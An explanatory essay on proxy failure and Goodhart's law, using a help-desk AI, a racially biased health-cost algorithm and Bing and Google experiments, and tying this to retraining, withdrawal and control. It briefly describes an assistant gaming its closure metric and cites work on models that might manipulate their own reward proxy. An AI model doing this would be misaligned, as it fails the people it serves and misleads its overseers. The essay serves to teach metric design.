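# When AI systems optimise an imperfect measure: failure in use, replacement, and what it means for keeping AI under control

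## Goals, proxies and what gets replaced

Developers build most AI systems by searching through many settings of a model, scoring each one, and keeping what scores best. The score is seldom what they care about. For example, a video service that wants viewers to be glad they watched may count minutes watched, and a chatbot developer that wants good answers may rely on thumbs-up ratings. Over an ordinary range, the score and the results developers want tend to improve together, but a harder search can keep raising the score while the results get worse. Someone then has to notice the problem, find the cause, and decide whether to fix the system, give it something else to optimise, or switch it off. Economists, teachers and biologists all ran into versions of this problem before AI developers did.

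The *goal* is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve, whether or not they can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The *criterion* is the rule or score, built from one or more proxies, that developers use to train, tune or choose the system. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process searches for whatever scores highest on the criterion.

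Suppose a software company puts an AI assistant on its help desk. The goal is to fix customers' problems, and the criterion is the share of tickets that the assistant closes. In spring, it closes 700 of every 1,000 tickets, and 630 of those customers have a working product afterwards. Engineers tune it over the summer. By autumn, it closes 900 of every 1,000, but only 540 of those customers have a working product. This is an example of *proxy failure*, in which the criterion keeps improving while performance on the goal gets worse.

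### Why anyone uses a proxy

Optimising fixed problems directly, instead of tickets, may not be feasible. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue that pursuing a goal directly is often very difficult or impossible. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for each dead rat and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people farmed rats for the money. When the programme ended, the farmers released their rats, which were now worthless.

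The officials could not have paid people for reducing the rat population, because they could not count the rats continuously, and even a perfect count would not have shown whose work had brought the number down. This is a limit on what an overseer can observe, which John and colleagues call "legibility". The help desk has the same problem, because the company can see that a ticket was closed but not whether the customer's computer is working an hour later.

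To design a proxy that matched a complex goal perfectly, people would also have to model every relevant factor and predict the results of every possible action, including in circumstances that have not arisen yet. The help desk's managers can pick a score that fits last year's tickets, but they cannot check it against products that the company has not launched.

Even an overseer who could see everything would still have to choose between options. To choose consistently, they must rank the options so that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Options ranked this way can each be given a single number, so a developer who must ship one version out of twenty ends up scoring them on one scale, whether explicitly or not. The score can combine a lot of information, such as speed, accuracy, cost and complaints, but somebody has to decide how much accuracy a second of delay is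 worth, and may get that wrong. John and colleagues concede that some goals, including social ones, do not fit any such ranking.

### What turns a proxy into a problem

An imperfect proxy does no damage if nobody acts on it. John and colleagues say that pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold together. The first is feedback, which means that someone rewards or selects on the proxy, with consequences for whatever is being selected. Higher stakes create more pressure. The second is that the system is complex enough to offer many ways of raising the proxy that serve the goal less or not at all.

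The help desk meets both conditions. Engineers keep the version of the assistant that closes the most tickets, and it can close them in many ways. It can give a correct answer, which also fixes the problem, or shut every ticket whose owner has not replied within three hours, which raises the score without fixing anything. Telling the engineers about the bug behind forty separate complaints might help customers more than either, but it closes no tickets. Tuning on closures therefore moves the assistant towards closing tickets without fixing problems and away from reporting bugs, especially because actions that serve only the proxy are often easier than actions that serve both the proxy and the goal.

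Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. A search that tries enough variants will sooner or later land on the ones that raise the number most efficiently, whatever they do to the goal. (The claim that more complexity makes this likelier is still a hypothesis. John and colleagues offer reasons for it and say that it awaits a rigorous test.)

Optimisation pressure does not always make a proxy fail. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal by cause and effect that nobody can raise one without the other. Others inflate but stay informative. If everyone's score rises by ten points, for example, the ranking stays the same. An overseer may be able to tolerate some noise, and one who is subject to outside pressure has a reason to limit the damage. A firm whose staff chase a useless number, for instance, starts to lose money. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between proxy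 and goal, mild or severe. The narrower meaning, in which results on the goal itself get worse, is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep a system running.

### Goodhart's law

The pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply to hold down inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's unsourced repost of a first-person account evidently by the economist Charles Goodhart, says the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked as targets.

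Goodhart, of the Bank of England, said at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists his conference paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. The reposted account describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin.

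The two versions make slightly different claims. Goodhart's is about what happens to the relationship between two quantities when an authority uses one to control the other, while Strathern's is about whether a measure is still informative. Strathern's also omits Goodhart's qualifier, "tend to". The slogan also leaves out a point in the reposted account, that authorities who set a target then have a reason to show that they have met it. They may change their own behaviour to do so, or choose not to intervene when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the figure.

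### Four ways for a proxy to break

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that the one name covers. They often occur together in practice.

The *regressional* variant is the simplest. In it, the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for a high M gets some high G and some lucky noise. If G and the noise both follow bell curves around zero, the expected G is M multiplied by G's share of the total variance. With equal variances, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. The same effect occurs when software teams pick a model. Suppose a team tests fifty models on 200 questions, and each model would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly. If each model's luck is independent, the best will score about 86% on the test,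 then drop back to 80% in use.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, argues that this isn't Goodhart's law. Taller players are still better on average, so the measure was imperfect before the selection and is no worse after it. This seems right if the noise follows a bell curve. The top score is then still the best bet, and although the result is disappointing, it doesn't get worse.

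But much depends on the noise following a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from the same equation and lets the noise follow a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If that tail is thicker than the goal's, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scorers. Roughly speaking, the highest scores come from the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. When the goal and the error both have thin tails, dependence does not change the nature of the effect, but they give an example with a thin-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which overoptimisation occurs.

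In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so someone who uses its readings to estimate damage will do badly in a hurricane. Similarly, suppose a shop's pricing program has seen only prices between £8 and £12 and has fitted a straight line in which daily sales equal 100 minus three times the price in pounds. The line fits those data well, but it puts the price with the highest revenue at £16.67, where the program has no data and the customers may all shop elsewhere. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general fault as underfitting, in which the model omits terms that are small in the observed range but large outside it. *Embedded Agency* adds that the change can be sharp as a system scales up, which makes this variant harder to anticipate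 than the regressional one.

Both of those can happen when a developer only selects among options, but the *causal* variant needs an intervention. For example, two school tests may correlate partly because both reward exam technique. If a teacher drills technique, marks rise on both, and a good mark on one becomes a weaker sign of a good mark on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the students are not necessarily worse off, but more drilling may achieve less and less.

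The software example involves a *reward model*, which developers train on human judgements and whose score they then use to train a second model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which mainly studies what happens when this second training goes too far, supposes that informative answers tend to be both long and good. The reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, in which case the second model learns to give longer answers that are no better.

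The *adversarial* variant needs another party with aims of its own. In the standard story, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment. (Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed"; the Hanoi rats are a similar example.) Search-engine optimisation is an example from software, where website owners shape their pages to suit the ranking algorithm. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a case that testing before release would miss, because the training data are clean and people start manipulating their inputs only when they face a prediction model and find it worthwhile.

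The model being trained can also be the adversary, if it manipulates its own proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) says that its models were too weak to do this, but that later models might be able to, and that its results might then no longer hold.

### Where the criterion gets in

A deployed AI system has usually passed through several objectives, which different people chose at different times. The help desk has at least four.

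The company bought a general-purpose language model from a supplier, choosing the one with the highest score on a public test, or *benchmark*. Engineers then trained the model on old tickets. The *training label* was a "resolved" box that human staff had ticked, sometimes in a hurry. Next, the engineers let the assistant practise and gave it a *reward* for each ticket it closed. The company now gives each new version to a tenth of customers for two weeks and releases it to everyone if the closure rate, the *launch metric*, rises.

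A repair in one of these places does not fix the others. Suppose the engineers change the reward so that it tracks real fixes, but nobody tells the people who run the launches. The improved assistant closes fewer tickets, so it fails its two-week trial and never ships. Even if no one had trained on closures, choosing the winner of each of thirty such trials a year would still optimise for them.

### Retraining, criterion replacement and withdrawal

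When the help desk goes wrong, its owners could replace any of three things. *Retraining* replaces the model but keeps the criterion. *Criterion replacement* changes what the system optimises. *Withdrawal* ends the automated use, and people answer the tickets again.

Retraining fixes a model that has become out of date. Suppose the company releases a new product, and the assistant has never seen a question about it. It will close fewer tickets and fix fewer problems. The number of closed tickets still tracks the number of fixed problems, so retraining the assistant on recent tickets will restore both.

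A new model given the same score would not solve the autumn problem, in which closures rose to 900 and fixes fell to 540. It would again learn to close tickets without fixing the problem, and perhaps do it better. People respond to such scores in much the same way. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial firm that tied helpline bonuses to a number of minutes per customer query. Its agents quickly found that they could meet that target, and new agents on the same bonus would have found the same.

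The remedy here is criterion replacement. For example, the company might count a ticket only if the customer confirms a week later that the fix held. In practice it would also retrain the model, but on the new measure. To learn whether the change had worked, it would need an *audit sample*, a set of cases it checks directly against the goal by a method the system is not optimised on. Staff could, for instance, call a hundred customers at random and ask whether their problem was fixed. The new score will have flaws too (customers who have given up do not answer surveys), so the company may enter a *replacement cycle* of optimising, finding a failure and replacing the measure again. John and colleagues, writing about arms races between overseers and those they oversee, call this the proxy treadmill.

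Now suppose the desk mostly handles data recovery. A wrong instruction can permanently destroy a customer's files, and the customer often discovers the loss months later, when opening a backup. More recent tickets would not help, and no score is available in time to distinguish a good answer from a ruinous one. The remedy is to withdraw the assistant. Doing so would also have stopped the harm in the other two cases, but customers would have lost every fix the assistant was still delivering.

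### Control

All of this assumes that the company can act. *Control* is the ability of the people responsible for a system to see what it does, change it, stop it and replace it. (Goodhart used "control purposes" to mean something else, steering an economy by one of its numbers.) A company can lose any part of this ability even if the software does nothing dramatic. If the managers' dashboard shows only closures, the autumn decline will look like an improvement. If the supplier owns the model and sets the reward, the managers may see the fault but be unable to change it. They may also find that no other product can read five years of their ticket records. And if they laid off the human agents in July, they can still switch the system off in October, but they will have nobody to answer the thousand tickets that arrive afterwards.

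## Choosing a criterion and testing it before release

The help desk's managers found out in autumn that closed tickets were a poor measure of fixed problems. They could have learned this in spring, before anyone tuned the assistant, by phoning a few hundred customers.

The managers first write down the goal, ideally before looking at what data the company has. The goal should be specific, such as "the customer's product still works a month later", because almost any number would satisfy a goal like "better ticket outcomes". They then list candidate proxies, such as closures, customer ratings, or the share of customers who don't contact the company again within a week. For each proxy, they ask what it leaves out and for whom. Closures don't show whether anybody fixed the problem, and ratings leave out customers who ignore surveys. A count of repeat contacts leaves out people who gave up,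 and a customer who struggles to write in the company's language may give up sooner than most. The managers then test the remaining proxies against the goal, using cases where someone has measured the goal directly.

A team can rule out some candidate criteria before collecting any data. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) repeats an earlier warning against any criterion that a team can easily raise by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Ticket closures fail this check because the assistant could close every ticket on arrival.

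### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Outsiders can rarely see inside a commercial algorithm, but this team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicted, and the patients' later health records.

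The goal was to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe this benefit directly, because it is the difference between what happens to a patient in the programme and what would have happened outside it. The health systems therefore assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The manufacturer then substituted costs for needs, training the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

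Cost was a reasonable candidate because sicker people cost more on average, the programme existed partly to save money, and insurers already hold detailed cost records. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it too judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

To test whether cost reflected need, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score, using data on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

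The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, and stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm was quite good at predicting cost, as its developers intended. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the cost predictions favoured neither group. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate cost forecast therefore had to understate Black patients' needs.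 *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. Comparing scores with patients' health, separately for each group, exposed the fault.

Next, the team changed the label. They trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest predictions under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. However, the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model and only 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. A health system that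 mainly wants to find expensive patients might therefore prefer the total-cost model, which is one reason to settle the goal first.

The count of illnesses is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often probably receive fewer diagnoses. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the researchers measured.

Doctors did not make up the difference. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, a gap that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

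PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reported that researchers trained a new version of the algorithm on patients' biological data instead of insurance claims. The old version had missed nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and the new one missed fewer than 8,000, a reduction of 84%. The researchers also offered health-care organisations free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM, a US health-care research foundation. These results don't show that any hospital stopped using the old version.

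Later work has tried to run the check sooner. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels on a small sample. Its developers report that 1,024 patients from the health-cost case, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a model meant to free up hospital beds by sending case managers to patients who were likely to leave soon. The model learned to predict longer stays for patients from poorer areas, who would then have received less help. The project ended before deployment.

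More data would not have fixed the cost label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that extra inputs can make a model better at predicting its label but worse at predicting the outcome its owners care about. Their main example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences there to build up the same record. A model that knows the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and so will wrongly rate them as more likely to commit crime. For simple linear cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the developer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the proxy and with the true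 outcome have opposite signs. To apply this rule, the developer has to know or assume the correlation with the true outcome, which the data seldom contain.

### Why comparing users is the wrong test for a launch metric

The hospital was ranking patients, so it made sense to compare patients. Product teams mostly use metrics to choose between versions of a product. They run an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the average metrics of the two groups. They need to know whether a change that raises the proxy also raises the goal, and they can't learn that by comparing individual users.

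Suppose that in spring, 640 of every 1,000 tickets at the help desk involve easy problems and 360 involve hard ones. The assistant closes 600 of the easy tickets and 100 of the hard ones, and passes the rest to human staff. No matter who handles them, 95% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones end up fixed. So 90% of customers whose tickets the assistant closed have a working product, compared with 65% of the others. This difference comes entirely from how hard the problems were, so closures look like an excellent proxy even though closing a ticket helped no one.

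The better test is to check whether the effects on the proxy and the goal moved together in past A/B tests where the company measured both. The invented record below lists each experiment's effects in percentage points.

| Past experiment | Tickets closed | No second contact within a week | Product works after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close tickets after three hours of silence | +8 | −2 | −1.5 |
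| Ask for the error message first | −5 | +3 | +2 |
| Add a large "solved" button | +12 | −1 | −1 |
| Pass hard cases to staff sooner | −6 | +4 | +3 |
| Use a friendlier greeting | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Give longer troubleshooting instructions | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| **Correlation with the goal across customers** | **+0.30** | **+0.10** | |
| **Correlation with the goal across experiments** | **−0.84** | **+0.93** | |

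A team that chose its measure by comparing customers would pick closures, and would then have got the direction wrong in four of the five experiments that moved the goal. The second-contact measure looks weak across customers because some people write in constantly however good the service is, while others give up quietly. But random assignment spreads both kinds of people evenly over the two versions, so their effects mostly cancel out when the team compares averages.

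Practitioners have reached a similar view. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants broadly expected user-level data to be misleading, because people with more free time use a service more this week and are also more likely to still be using it in six months, whatever the service does. They preferred to learn from experiments whenever enough were available. A 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio company, supports this preference. It varied how many advertisements listeners heard, and researchers compared its results with estimates from a range of non-experimental methods, some with elaborate statistical controls. Those estimates were often biased, and a few had the wrong sign.

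Small experiments can also mislead. The proxy and the goal are measured on the same people, so if the new version draws more keen customers by chance, both numbers rise even though the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test for this problem in which users are randomly reassigned to versions after the experiment. The resulting fake experiments contain no real effects, but strong relationships between the metrics still appear. One remedy is to split each experiment's users into two random halves, then measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the goal in the other. The true effect of the change is still present in both halves, but a chance excess of keen customers in one half no longer raises both numbers.

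### When a short-term measure can stand in for a later outcome

The help desk waited a month for each entry in the last column. Many goals take longer than that to measure. According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical A/B tests last between three days and three months, while the platforms care about results over quarters and years.

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. In AIDS research, a count of one type of white blood cell served as a *surrogate* for deaths, which take years to observe. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for such a substitution. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) writes it as A ⊥ Y | S, X, where A is the treatment, Y the long-term outcome, S the short-term measures and X what was known about the person beforehand. This means that once S and X are known, also knowing A would not improve a forecast of Y. For the help desk,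 customers with the same background and the same record of second contacts must be equally likely to renew next year whether they dealt with the new assistant or the old one.

It is a strong assumption that a short-term measure captures a change's whole effect on a later outcome, and *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) distinguishes two ways it can fail. The change may affect the later outcome by a route that the short-term measure misses, as when the assistant's advice works for a week but quietly corrupts the customer's backups. Or a hidden factor may drive both the short-term measure and the later outcome. For example, customers with an IT department rarely write in twice and nearly always renew, which makes avoiding a second contact look more valuable than it is. At worst, the short-term measure rises while the long-term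 outcome falls, which is known as the *surrogate paradox*. Permanent changes are especially hard to assess because they go on affecting users after the test ends, so a measure taken during the test can hardly capture their whole effect.

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a *surrogate index*, which combines many short-term measures in the hope of covering more of the routes by which a change affects the long-term outcome. Analysts first use historical data to learn how to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term measures. They then run a short experiment, predict the outcome for each participant, and compare the average predictions for the two versions.

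Suppose the index uses a single measure, whether a customer has a second contact. In past years, 80% of customers with no second contact renewed, as did 60% of the others. A new assistant raises the share with no second contact from 70% to 75%. The predicted renewal rate rises from 74% to 75%, an estimated long-term effect of one percentage point. This estimate is right only if the company assigned customers at random, Prentice's condition holds, and the 80% and 60% from past years still apply to customers in the new experiment. Adding more measures makes the index less likely to miss a route, but does not remove hidden causes such as the IT department.

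The index has done fairly well where researchers could check it against long-term results. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), its estimates after the first month were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used experiments at Netflix and found that the gain from running more and shorter tests probably outweighed the extra reliability of waiting.

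A much simpler measure may do nearly as well. Sigerson and colleagues report that the short-run version of the long-run metric is often hard to beat, such as using this week's visits as a stand-in for visits in six months. They note that at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. That is encouraging, although two months is not very long. The workshop's participants also distrusted complicated indices because managers stop believing an index when it moves and nobody can explain why.

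### Choosing between a close proxy and a steady one

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, avoid Prentice's condition. They treat a company's past A/B tests as a sample from one population of experiments, and look for the proxy whose *measured* effect in the next test will best track the *true* effect on the long-term outcome. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between those two quantities, which works out as

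quality = r / √(1 + noise ÷ spread)

Here r is the correlation, across experiments, between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-term outcome. The noise is the variance that chance adds to the measured effect on the proxy, and it is inversely proportional to the number of users. The spread is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments.

Suppose one proxy has an r of 0.9, but in a small test its noise is eight times its spread. Its quality is 0.9 ÷ 3, or 0.30. A second proxy has an r of 0.6 and noise 0.44 times its spread, so its quality is 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.50, which makes it the better choice. If the company runs the test on a hundred times as many users, the noise becomes very small. The first proxy's quality then rises to about 0.87, while the second's rises only to about 0.60. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment as well as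 on the product.

Nobody can observe true effects directly, so Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate how they vary by fitting a statistical model that separates them from the noise in the old experiments. They can also combine several proxies into one score, using the mathematics of investment portfolios to avoid giving large weights to two proxies that move together. On 307 A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system, the combined scores compared favourably with several alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that treating every experiment as a draw from the same population is a strong assumption, though they found no significant evidence against it in their data.

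Sometimes a test is large enough to measure the long-term outcome itself, but only roughly. For these cases, *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a weighting between the proxy and the *north star*, the industry's name for the metric that measures business success directly. The proxy should get more weight when its effects have tracked the north star's more closely in past experiments. When the proxy is excellent and large tests are costly, it also makes sense to run more experiments and make each one smaller.

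### Bing's bad results and good numbers

A plausible criterion can be badly misleading. In an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user went up by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had two top-level goals, its share of all search queries and its revenue per search. By the nearest available measures of those goals, the broken version looked like a large improvement.

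The explanation is simple enough. People who can't find an answer search again, and when the ordinary results are bad, the advertisements look more relevant. To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The first factor, the number of users, is no use in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users see each version. The second, sessions per user, should go up, since satisfied users come back. The third, queries per session, should generally go down, because a good search engine answers the question quickly. But a user who gives up also makes fewer queries, so Kohavi and colleagues want to minimise this factor only on condition that users complete their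 tasks.

Suppose a typical user has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, for a total of 20 queries. A bug that pushes queries per session to 2.2 raises the total to 22. If the annoyed user later drops to eight sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6. A short test would record only the rise. Sessions per user became a key part of Bing's criterion. Kohavi and colleagues also advise against using revenue per user without other constraints.

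Their argument assumed that worse results would eventually drive people away. Bing's staff later tested this by deliberately making results less relevant, in an experiment cited by Sigerson and colleagues. Users put more effort into refining their queries, gradually lost confidence, and came back less often. Making a product worse on purpose is a useful way to test any criterion, provided the harm is small and reversible. If the score goes up when the product gets worse, the team learns that the criterion can reward harmful changes.

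A proxy can also rise because of how a company counts it. Another Bing experiment added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a result. The code slowed users slightly, yet recorded clicks increased. Browsers lose some click reports when they move to the next page quickly, so the most likely explanation is that the delay let more reports through.

### Google's advertising experiments

While Bing's team reasoned its way to a better criterion, Google's search-advertising group measured the slow effect directly and built a criterion from the measurements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines how people's willingness to click on advertisements changes with experience. Users who see poor advertisements may learn to ignore them, which the group called ads blindness, and good ones may have the opposite effect.

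Running an A/B test for several months is not enough to isolate the learned effect, because the immediate effect of a change such as adding advertisements is usually much larger and drifts with the seasons and with other updates. The researchers first solved this by adding a final period in which both groups got identical treatment. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had experienced earlier.

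That method gives no answer until the treatment is over. Their second design compares two groups of users who see the new version on the same day. One group has been seeing it for weeks. The other is drawn at random each day from a large pool of users who nearly always see the old version. Since both groups see the same version when measured, the gap between them shows what the first group has learned so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves.

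The quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on drove the learning. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the conference paper behind this work, measured that quality by the advertisement's relevance and the page it led to. Google could therefore predict the long-term effect from quality measures available in a short test, and the group built those predictions into a new long-term criterion for judging experiments.

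This change led Google to alter the formula that ranks advertisements in its auctions in 2011, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after the click. Over two years Google also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They concede that short tests might have supported the view that more advertisements mean more money.

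Each study took about three months, so even Google had very few data points to build the model from. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that when several studies test similar changes, standard checks can seriously overstate a model's accuracy. They preferred simple, interpretable models. They are Google employees reporting on Google's success, but their experimental design is sound and other companies can copy it.

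### What past experiments cannot catch

All of this relies on the next change resembling earlier ones. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company whose past experiments show that changes that brought more people back on day 7 also brought more back on day 60. Its engineers then start sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 visits jump, but the old relationship came from people enjoying the product, and a notification doesn't make it more enjoyable. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and it can happen even when a measure has a perfect score on past experiments. The help desk could quickly make its second-contact measure useless in the same way by hiding the contact button.

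Even without gaming, a relationship learned from one kind of change may not hold for another. Sigerson and colleagues warn against applying an index built on notification experiments to ranking changes, and note that simple proxies do worse for new products and radical redesigns.

The record of past experiments is also unrepresentative. Teams tend to stop a test early when its effects are very large, and they stop obviously harmful changes first, so long experiments include few of the disasters that a careful developer most wants to learn about. Many companies also have too few long experiments for a complicated index, which needs at least one for every component. The workshop's participants thought that reversals between short-run and long-run effects were rare, and suspected that published work overrepresents them because they make better stories. They may be right, but they listed changes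 to content quality, the kind of change that misled Bing, among the exceptions, and said that systematic public evidence is scarce.

Some people are missing from the data, since a two-week test includes many heavy users but nobody who stayed away throughout. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment on users cannot capture how advertisers or publishers react. An average effect can also hide a group that does worse, so a proxy could agree with the goal in every past experiment and still lead to the hospital's mistake. Only a separate comparison for each group would reveal this.

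The long-term outcome may be a proxy too. The platforms in the workshop wanted to predict long-term business results, but a test that links this week's visits to next year's visits does not show that the visits did anyone any good. Renewals at the help desk have the same problem, since a customer may renew because switching is too much trouble. Someone eventually has to telephone customers to find out whether the help desk helped them.

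Past experiments were also run under a particular level of optimisation pressure. The six changes in the help desk's table were ordinary ideas that engineers thought might help customers. If the company now trains the assistant directly on second contacts, the behaviours that score best may be nothing like those changes.

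## Deciding how hard to optimise

Suppose the help desk's managers adopt second contacts as their criterion because this measure tracked working products well in past experiments. The engineers must then decide how hard to optimise for it. They could compare five versions of the assistant or five thousand, train it for a day or a month, and let it differ a little or a lot from the model they started with. Each choice affects the optimisation pressure, and a proxy that is safe at one level of pressure can fail at another.

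### Gains that are partly luck

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a high score is partly luck, and the fraction of the gain that is real equals the goal's share of the variance in scores. Suppose the versions that the engineers could build would fix 60% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between versions. A short trial estimates each version's rate with an independent error, which also has a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow bell curves, the goal's share of the variance is 9 ÷ 18, so half of any apparent gain is real. A version that scores 70% will therefore fix about 65% of problems in use. A trial a quarter of the size doubles the standard deviation of the error to 6 points. The goal's share then falls to 9 ÷ 45, and a version that scores 70% will fix only about 62%.

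Searching through more versions does not change these shares. In the larger trial, the top-scoring version out of 10 scores about 6.5 points above average and is really 3.3 points better. The top-scoring version out of 1,000 scores about 13.8 points above average and is really 6.9 points better. The gap between the score and the real gain widens, but the real gain also grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore infer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if real performance falls as the search widens, either the noise has a different shape or something else is wrong.

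### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

A proxy usually leaves out part of the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of features, and people want more of each one. The goal depends on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources, and each feature has a minimum value.

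"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimising the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor in that state. If the search stopped with an omitted feature above its floor, lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy counts would raise the proxy, so the search could not have finished.

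Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the goal is the sum of the four scores. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The highest possible total is 20, with each score at 5. If the designers optimise a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the goal ended below its starting point whichever two features they put in the proxy.

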